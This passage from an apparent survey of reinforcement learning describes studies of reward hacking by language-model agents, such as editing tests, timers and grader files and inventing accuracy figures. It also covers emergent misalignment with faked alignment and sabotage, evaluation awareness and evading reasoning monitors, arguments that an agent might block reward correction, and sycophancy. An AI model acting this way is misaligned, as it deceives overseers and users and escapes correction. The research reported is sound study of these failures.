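Resetting the machine makes it easy to practice repeatedly, but it also removes the consequences of a mistake. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that does nothing and an agent that deletes the company's database both receive 0. Zhu and colleagues warn about this problem in financial and database work, where an agent may be unable to undo a bad step. Their trained models were better at recovering from errors but no better at avoiding them, which is a problem when an error, such as a mistaken payment, can't be reversed. A designer can penalize harmful actions, but only those that the designer has thought of and the grader can detect.

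Copied websites such as WebArena's shop also lack the constant changes of the live web, and most environments lack live users. In a few, such as τ-bench from 2024, a language model plays the customer, which allows for follow-up questions and changes of mind. But the simulated customer may be more patient or predictable than a real one, and an agent could learn habits that don't work with real customers.

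Training on long projects is slow because the reward can take weeks to arrive, and better simulation won't remove this difficulty. In 2025, DeepSeek found even software tests, which give a result within minutes or hours, too slow for large-scale training. If a project took two weeks and its reward came only at the end, 10,400 updates in sequence would take 400 years. Agents may work faster than people, and developers can reward intermediate results, run many projects at once or make fewer updates. But intermediate rewards are again proxies, and running more projects at once doesn't shorten the time needed to learn whether a design still works after a month of use.

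## 2025–2026: reward hacking by language-model agents

The agent in *CoastRunners* could collect points in an unintended way, but it couldn't edit the scoreboard. An agent that can run commands sometimes can. In a typical coding task, the program under repair, the tests and the record of the results are all files on one virtual machine. The reward is then

r = g(program, tests, records),

where g is the grader. The designer wants the agent to improve the program, but the agent may be able to change all three inputs.

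The survey by Wang and colleagues treats altering the tests, logs or tools as a separate kind of reward hacking. A model can pad its answers or guess a correct result just by writing text, but it needs tools to alter the tests.

In April 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its trials of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one trial o3 changed how the computer measured time, so that its program appeared to run very fast. In another it copied reference answers that the grader had already computed.

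Even a 1% rate of reward hacking can grow quickly in training. Suppose a task is too hard for the model to solve, but one attempt in 100 passes by tampering with the tests. If a group of 16 attempts contains one such pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, the same as it would give a lone correct solution, and gives each of the 15 failures −0.26.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The tasks cover four kinds of work: preparing data and training a small prediction model, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up slow code, and rebuilding records scattered over several files. Each kind has six steps, which agents are given separately or in chains. The agents could run commands and read and write files, but had no internet access. Their instructions didn't mention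 cheating or monitoring.

A grader outside the agent's machine recomputed the answers, and a separate program searched each run's log for shortcuts, so a run could be correct and still count as a hack. For example, an o3 agent that had to find certain entries in a large log found a file with the grader's list of them and copied it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its report, found that it only looked for accuracy figures, and made up plausible ones for a model it had never trained.

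Thaman tested 13 models. Seven of them show the range.

| Share of runs with a hack | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions had more data and tighter limits but offered the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models hacked at a higher rate. For models with rates near zero, the increase could be due to chance. With this number of runs, a model with a measured rate of 0% could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%.

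Rates also rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. Thaman attributes this to the fifth step being the first one graded on data the agent can't see, so the agent can't check its honest work. Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to cheat, but that alone would produce a steady rise.

Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the hacks came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many of the other 28%.

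#### What the DeepSeek pair can show

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero were trained from the same pretrained model, so differences in architecture or pretraining data can't explain why R1-Zero hacked far more often in all four kinds of work. But the models differ in more than reinforcement learning. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating good answers, a stage that R1-Zero skipped. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, or imitation may have suppressed a habit that the pretrained model already had. Running the same tasks on the pretrained model would help separate these explanations.

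Thaman calls the comparison observational but finds the same pattern at other companies, where models trained mostly to reason by reinforcement learning hacked more than their sibling models. But the Claude 4.5 models, which had no hacks on the standard tasks, were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate of hacking.

#### Closing the gaps

Thaman then restricted access to the grader's files, protected the tests, verified each step and tightened the checks on answer format. These simple measures cut the hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, they only close gaps that somebody has thought of, and a more capable agent may find others.

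### When more training does not help

If an agent exploits its reward because it hasn't mastered a task, further training might stop the hacking. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles that DeepMind published in 2017. In some of these, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted.

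In one puzzle, a boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the hidden score depends on getting round the track. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the puzzle, ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. In another puzzle, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always subtracts them. All four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

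The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of these failures may have been misunderstandings. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A reasoning version scored 48 without that instruction. Good scores could also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, one model did well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

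Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After training, the larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 in the boat race, with a hidden score near 0. In the supervisor puzzle, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding randomness. None of these removed the failures, and the prompt to explore only delayed them.

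They attribute both failures to poor exploration, but their figures suggest different causes. Full laps would have earned an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what the models got by going back and forth, so the reward favoured the right behaviour but the models never tried it. In the supervisor puzzle, an observed reward of 40 is already about the maximum. More exploration can't help, because the reward itself makes the shortcut worthwhile.

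Training with a correct reward did not always produce the intended behavior. It worked well in a puzzle where the position of the lava changed between training and testing. But on an island, most of the models learned to walk into the surrounding water, because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering about. It is unclear whether these results carry over to agents with real tools.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

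In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which presents evidence that learning to cheat on coding tests can lead a model to worse behaviour. They taught a pretrained model a few ways to make tests report a pass without a working solution, either by describing the hacks in the prompt or by training it on invented articles and papers about them. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where these hacks worked.

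Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three remedies. The first is to prevent the hacking, for example by closing gaps in the tests. The second is to make safety training more varied, because training on ordinary chats improved the model's behaviour in chats but left problems in agent tasks. The third is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the wider misconduct largely disappears. A likely reason is that hacking no longer gives the model practice in breaking instructions.

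#### A partial replication

Anthropic's models and training environments are not public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They used competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

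The hacking itself was easy to reproduce. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack anyway under most training settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. One of the worst models, a small Olmo, framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials of the other three. A comparison model trained with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly toward misconduct. In two of the four models, the documents raised the misconduct score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own work.

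Inoculation prompting gave unclear results too. On two of the tests, misconduct was highest after training with the permissive prompts, the reverse of what Anthropic found, though there was only one training run per prompt. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the models didn't need to learn a general habit of cheating because three simple hacks are easy to memorise. They add that larger models, or models with a stronger sense of their own character, might respond differently.

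In some runs, a penalty for drifting from the original model was associated with more cases in which the model hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. This effect matters for monitoring, but the comparison covered few runs, so it needs follow-up before it can be considered established.

### Loopholes in written rules

Laws and contracts resemble proxy rewards, since they set measurable conditions that stand in for a purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems to test whether training would lead a model to find their loopholes. Thirty-two came from real regulations, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those loopholes to invented worlds.

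A language model with 30 billion parameters read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan. A second language model worked out the plan's consequences and score. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. But each loophole it used successfully was added to a list of forbidden strategies, so it had to keep finding new ones.

The model's plans matched 61.25% of the known loopholes in the 32 real systems and about 52% in the other 40. One of the real systems covered airline tickets and, much like the travel assistant's reward, rewarded the traveller for arriving as cheaply as possible. A single plan for that system combined tricks that nine of the ten amendments had targeted.

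Training was only partly responsible. Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the untrained model, and these matched 53.75% of the known loopholes in the real systems. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one (60.6% against 52.1%). The model may have read about the real loopholes during pretraining. However, the best version trained on the real systems beat direct training on the other two sets by more than 15 percentage points, which suggests it had learned something general about searching for loopholes.

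When penalties were raised up to twentyfold, the model took longer to find the first loophole but still found most of them. It flagged only 37% of its own loopholes when asked to review them. It often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused to maximise a score, even when this produced the same strategies. These results come from a simulation with a language model as judge, so they don't measure economic damage. The same method could help a legislature test a draft rule before it takes effect, if experts check the output.

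### Hacks that pass between agents

Companies increasingly divide coding work among several agents, which read one another's plans and programs. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to hack, using a method based on MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. They then gave examples of these models' code to 14 other models, which worked on different problems. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

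After five examples from the more influential hacker, confirmed hacks appeared in 73% of programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74% from Claude Opus 4.7, 16% from Claude Opus 5 and 0.2% from GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 failed a problem and retried with feedback from the tests, it hacked in 15% to 25% of those retries, depending on the number of examples.

These models' weights did not change, so the hack spread by imitation. It also spread through plans written in ordinary language. Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 41% of problems when a hacking planner advised it and revised the plan after each failure, but it never hacked with a clean planner.

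Hu and colleagues worked out when a hack will spread along a chain of agents in which each copies from the last. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs contains a hack, and each agent sees k examples. The chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. If θ is the chance that the agent then adopts it, and u is the agent's honest success rate, the share in the next round is about

x′ = (kθ / u) x.

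With k at 5 and θ at 0.1, the share falls to 0.63 of its former size if agents solve 80% of problems honestly, but doubles if they solve only 25% honestly. The risk is greatest on hard problems, where there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. In one chain of Gemini agents, the hacks became more common after the original hacker left, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

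Far fewer hacks got through when a separate agent had to review and approve each program, and some reviewers stopped nearly all of them. But the reviewers also rejected some legitimate solutions, and most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the weak tests.

### What cheating does to measurement

Hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained very different estimates depending on how it treated cheating.

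| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four attempts are discarded. None of these rates measures how many of the four tasks the model could have solved honestly. METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so they also provide little evidence about tasks of that length.

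In a newer comparison, the start-up Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios and found hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

A low rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Golechha and colleagues found that one of their hacking models misbehaved slightly less when told it was being evaluated. This reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave ethically did.

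### Does provoked hacking matter in ordinary use?

Critics can object that many of these experiments provoke the behaviour they report. Researchers described the hacks to the models, left the tests open to them and picked problems too hard to solve honestly. This is a strong objection to treating the rates as forecasts. The 65% for framing a colleague and the 74% for Claude Opus 4.7 apply to the situations the researchers set up, and are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent will cheat.

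This objection is weaker against the claim that agents hack without provocation. Thaman planted no exploits and set up the standard tasks as public benchmarks such as SWE-bench do. METR was trying to measure ability when it found o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that agents under evaluation had broken into outside organisations' systems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that both companies paused some training during August and September, and that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

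Ordinary use also varies in how closely it resembles the experiments. Someone who asks for a summary and reads it gives the agent no test to tamper with. A company that lets an agent repair code overnight and accepts whatever passes the tests comes close to the experimental conditions, especially if the repair is hard. The company could estimate how often reward hacking occurs by checking a random sample of accepted repairs against tests the agent never had access to. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if 1% of accepted repairs were hacks, a sample of 300 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

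## 2025–2026: rewards and goals that change during learning

When developers find a reward hack, they usually fix the reward and train again. Several recent proposals instead revise the reward during training. These systems need a way to judge which revisions are improvements, and in most of them that method stays fixed.

### Rewards taken from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents will soon learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, over months or years, and less from human text. They object to the common practice of rewarding language models with a person's rating of an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call "prejudgement". For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it instead of asking someone who has eaten the cake. An agent trained on prejudgements cannot discover a strategy that is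 better than its raters realise, because they would mark it down.

Their alternative is a grounded reward, which measures the effects of the agent's actions. An education assistant might earn reward from exam results, and a science agent from the measured strength of a new material. People's reports also count if they describe consequences, such as how tired someone feels after exercising.

Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level reward to serve users with different goals. At the lower level, the agent maximises a combination of measured signals. At the upper level, a function, perhaps a neural network, chooses and combines those signals according to the user's goal, and the user's feedback adjusts the function.

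Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and the lower-level reward is

r = (thousands of steps a day) + w × (hours of sleep a night).

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening walks | 8 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 38 |
| Runs before dawn | 14 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 36 |
| False entries in the health app | 20 | 8 | 28 | 52 |

If the assistant can't write to the health app, it starts by recommending runs before dawn. The user is soon exhausted and gives it poor ratings, so the upper level raises w. Once w passes 3, evening walks earn more reward than the runs, so a few ratings have changed what the assistant will pursue for months.

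If the assistant can write to the app, false entries earn the most reward at every positive value of w, because they record more steps and sleep. The user's complaints may show that something is wrong, but no change to w can fix it. The upper level would need another signal, such as heart rate, which would help only if the assistant can't falsify it too.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept that one can view the user's feedback as a single overall reward, which the system maximises by constructing a lower-level reward. This is the structure of the optimal reward problem from 2009, with the user's feedback as the measure of success, so there is still a fixed objective, one level above the reward the system constructs.

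Silver and Sutton also recall the claim in *Reward is enough* that pursuing one simple reward can demand many skills. An assistant that had to raise a user's step count for several years might learn about injuries, weather and motivation, but it might also learn to make the user feel guilty. They concede that pursuing one such signal doesn't seem to give users an AI they can steer, so they add the upper level.

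### Can people keep correcting the reward?

Silver and Sutton see the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause alarm, the upper level could change its reward before the agent did serious damage. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's aims and what people want.

Byrnes (2025), in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that the second level does not help if every reward it can choose is dangerous. He imagines an upper level that sets weights on 100 measurements, such as body mass index or company profits, and calls the resulting space of rewards a "snake pit". A sufficiently capable agent with a fitness reward might do best by forcing its user to exercise, and changing the weights would only change which exercise it forced the user to do. He acknowledges that the chapter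 is vague and that he may have misread the proposal.

His other objection is to the correction itself. Developers now edit the reward when they notice a fault in an agent's behavior. Byrnes expects this to work well until an agent can plan around the developers, at which point it would treat an edit like any other obstacle. Suppose the fitness assistant has learned its values with w at 1 and can foresee that a complaint will raise w to 4. After the change it will recommend evening walks, worth 15.5 by its present values, instead of runs, worth 19.5. By its present values, it therefore gains 4 if it can block the complaint. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it.

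The disagreement depends on what kind of agent developers build. Correction suits the faults Silver and Sutton describe, which appear gradually and which people can undo. Byrnes is concerned with agents that hide a fault until it is too late to correct it. He thinks language models are a partial exception, because most of their behaviour comes from human text, but expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning supplies more of their ability. Rewarding the assistant only for the next hour's results would also reduce the danger, but the assistant would then have no reason to make the long-term plans that the proposal was meant to encourage. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but says that nobody has one.

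### When user approval enters the reward

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

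A modest change in reward weights can reverse a model's preference. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest answer wins 7.2 to 6.6. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.4.

The new model had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model. The trial relied on users' reactions, as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

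The case is weaker evidence against grounded rewards. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, before acting on the advice, so most of these ratings are prejudgements by Silver and Sutton's definition. OpenAI had also made several changes at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The case still shows what can go wrong at the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme, where a user's satisfaction determines which reward is correct.

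### Rubrics, and feedback on parts of an answer

Many tasks have no checkable answer and no consequence that can be measured quickly. For these tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of written criteria against which a language model scores each answer. Jin and colleagues used rubrics to train a model that writes small web applications. Each criterion describes something a user could check, such as whether a panel opens after a click, without specifying how to program it.

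The reward gives partial credit, but GRPO still applies the same advantage to every token. The grader therefore also identifies the code that probably caused each failure. If an application scores below its group's average, the update makes its tokens less likely, with three times the usual weight on tokens in the identified code, 1.5 times on closely related code, and the normal weight on the rest.

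An application can contain a fault and still be better than the others in its group. Its advantage is then positive, so extra weight on the faulty lines would make them more likely. In this case the method gives those lines their normal weight and everything else a weight of 1.2.

| Training after imitation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every criterion is met | 27.00% |
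| Partial credit | 33.00% |
| Partial credit, with faulty code always pushed down | 37.00% |
| Partial credit, with weights that depend on the advantage | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward produced almost no improvement, which is consistent with GRPO's difficulty with groups in which every attempt fails. Pointing to the faulty code added more improvement than partial credit did. The gains were uneven across the six kinds of application, and the pass rate for tools fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

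The objective in this method does not change, because the rubric for each request stays the same throughout training. The grader only gives the learner more information about why an attempt fell short.

### Revising the grader during training

A fixed rubric can become less useful as the model improves. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways this happens. The model may learn to exploit the rubric, it may start writing kinds of answers the rubric doesn't cover, or its answers may all get nearly the same score.

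Nearly equal scores are a particular problem for GRPO. Suppose four stories score 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, the last story gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as one success would get alongside three failures. If the extra 0.1 is only noise in the grader, the model trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real success.

Adding a criterion may not be enough, because the result also depends on how the grader combines scores. Suppose an essay with invented statistics scores 9 on four criteria and 2 on a new criterion for supported claims. Its average is 7.6, higher than that of an honest essay that scores 7 on all five. If the grader instead averages the first four criteria and deducts 3 points for invented figures, the honest essay scores higher, 7 to 6.

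Li and colleagues therefore let a language model revise the whole grading system, including the criteria, the scoring method and the way scores are combined. Every five training steps it does the following:

1. It reads the policy's recent answers and the scores they received, and looks for a fault in the grading.
2. If it finds one, it proposes several specific repairs.
3. The program applies the old system and each repaired version to the same recent answers.
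4. It adopts the version that best corrects the fault while leaving the scores of sound answers alone and still telling answers to the same request apart. If none is better, the old system stays.

The resulting models came first on tests of writing and roleplay according to all three language-model judges, ahead of models trained with fixed rubrics or with either of two methods that adapt only the criteria. They improved on the original policy by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in roleplay. Li and colleagues also report less reward hacking.

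The replay in step 3 is a safeguard, because a repair has to work on actual answers before it affects training. However, it covers only faults that the revising model has detected. If that model is biased toward confident prose, it may treat a confidently worded fabrication as a sound answer and protect its score. The three judges are also language models, so they may share this bias. The instructions for what counts as a fault and a good repair now set the objective, and they do not change.

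### Training the reward model and the tasks together

In RLAnything, Wang and colleagues train the policy, the reward model and the supply of tasks together. For every step the agent takes, the reward model votes three times on whether the step was good (+1) or bad (−1). The step's reward is

R = O + λ × (average vote),

where O is 1 if the whole attempt passed the final check and −1 if it failed, and λ is normally 1. The reward model trains at the same time, and each vote v earns it R × v.

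Suppose an attempt fails, and the votes on one step are good, good and bad. The average vote is 0.33, so R is −0.67. The two "good" votes each receive −0.67 and the "bad" vote receives 0.67, so the reward model becomes more likely to rate such a step bad. With λ at 1, unanimous votes can cancel the final check but never outweigh it. With λ at 4, the same votes would make R equal to 0.33, and the reward model would be trained to agree with its own majority vote even though the attempt failed.

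Wang and colleagues tested this by training the reward model with λ = 1 and λ = 4 in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Raising λ to 4 increased the model's accuracy in judging single steps from 55.5% to 57.4%, measured against a stronger model's judgments, but lowered its accuracy in predicting final outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

The tasks change too. A language model rewrites a task to be harder if the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, and easier if the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, often by adding hints about the agent's mistakes. This also helps the reward model. When the agent always fails, a reward model can do well by labeling every step bad, without learning to tell good steps from bad ones.

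| What changed during training | OSWorld, familiar tasks | OSWorld, unfamiliar tasks | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 19.8% | 51.1% | 59.3% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 60.2% | 63.6% |

Each addition helped, but most of the gain came from training the policy alone. On the unfamiliar OSWorld tasks, training the reward model as well added only 0.2 points.

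The system accepts a rewritten task only if the agent's success rate moves in the intended direction and stays within the limits. A check that wrongly accepts bad work would also raise the success rate, so this test could let a faulty task through. A stronger model solved between 94.2% and 96.7% of the accepted tasks at least once in 16 tries, depending on the setting. This shows that most of the tasks were possible, but it is weaker evidence that their checks were right.

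Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on the improved reward model's votes alone, which did better than a policy trained only on the final checks. This could reduce the need for people to write a grading script for every task. But the reward model had learned from such scripts, so they still set the objective indirectly.

### Agents that revise their own rewards and goals

An agent could also change its reward without a separate designer. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) on a population of simple creatures in a simulated ecosystem, where changes threatened their survival. The creatures altered their own reward functions as they learned. They gave up an initially rewarded behaviour that turned out to be harmful, strengthened useful ones, and responded appropriately to new items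 in their world.

A method that changes the reward during learning needs some sign that the present reward is wrong. Suppose a creature gets a reward of 1 for eating red berries, and whenever a meal provides less energy than expected, an updating rule lowers that reward by half the shortfall. The berries then become poisonous, and a meal that was expected to add 2 units of energy removes 1 instead. The shortfall is 3, so the reward drops from 1 to −0.5 and the creature starts to avoid the berries. This rule would not detect a poison that harmed only the creature's offspring, because it uses only the creature's energy. A creature that revises its reward still needs a rule for doing so, and in a simulation the programmer writes that rule.

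In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a language-model agent choose its own tasks. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model, without further training. The agent could list, read and write files, and it kept a long-term memory in one of them. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious. At the start of each run, it proposed a task and then tried to carry it out.

The agent solved the tasks it set itself very well but chose them badly. Left alone for many runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all common exercises in its training data. It often reread the same files repeatedly. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task and proposed it again in the next run. When a user asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task but did not save the request, so the effect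 soon wore off.

Some of these failures had simple remedies. The agent chose more varied tasks when Nachkov and colleagues told it to record each task along with its actions and their results. They did not count how often the behaviors they describe occurred, and a model with 4 billion parameters is a poor guide to what the largest models would do. They suggest that training could teach agents to choose worthwhile tasks. That would require a reward for choosing well, so someone would again have to define what makes a task worthwhile. In this experiment, the instructions and the pretrained model's tendencies took the place of an objective.

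### Networks that stop learning

A revised reward is useful only if the agent can still learn from it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that standard neural networks gradually lose this ability when they train on one task after another. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then repeated this with new pairs. Although the later tasks were no harder, with one common setting its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

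A network that has lost plasticity learns new skills badly. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

One cause is easy to see in a single unit. Many networks use units that output

max(0, wx + b),

where x is the input and w and b are adjustable. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, w is 2 and b is −1. The unit is active whenever x is above 0.5. If a large update moves b to −3, then 2x − 3 is negative for every possible input and the output is always 0. Small changes to w or b no longer affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and training never revives the unit. Dohare and colleagues found that such dead units accumulated over time. The networks' weights also grew larger, which makes further learning slower, and their units became less varied.

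Loss of plasticity also occurred in reinforcement learning. An agent trained with PPO learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. The agent did well at first, but its performance declined as the changes continued. Loss of plasticity is one possible reason why the original OpenAI Five levelled off below an agent trained from scratch.

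Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a very small share of the units. It estimates each unit's usefulness from how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer, then gives the least useful units new random input weights. A new unit's output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the method protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of image tasks. But the method measures only recent usefulness. A unit that matters only in a rare emergency may look idle for months, and replacing it would erase what the network had learned about emergencies.

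### Learning after deployment

Most language models learn nothing permanent from their users because their weights stay fixed between releases. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write its own study notes on a new passage and then update its weights on them. The updated model answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. The reward for the notes depended on how well the updated model answered, so the questions gave the note-writing a fixed objective. As the model learned more passages in sequence, it became worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

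Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they aim to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The networks in Dohare and colleagues' experiments were at least tens of thousands of times smaller than the planned one, and it is unclear how far large language models suffer from the same loss of plasticity.

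The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains on live use. In September 2025 it described a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and that it retrained several times a day on which suggestions people accepted. An accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one cost 0.25, and showing nothing earned 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

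so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that people accepted them 28% more often. Acceptance is a quick consequence of the suggestion, but it comes before anyone knows whether the code will cause trouble a month later.

Cursor later applied similar training to its coding agent and reported in March 2026 that the agent had found gaps in the reward. The company had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another stage, it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and rewrote the reward.
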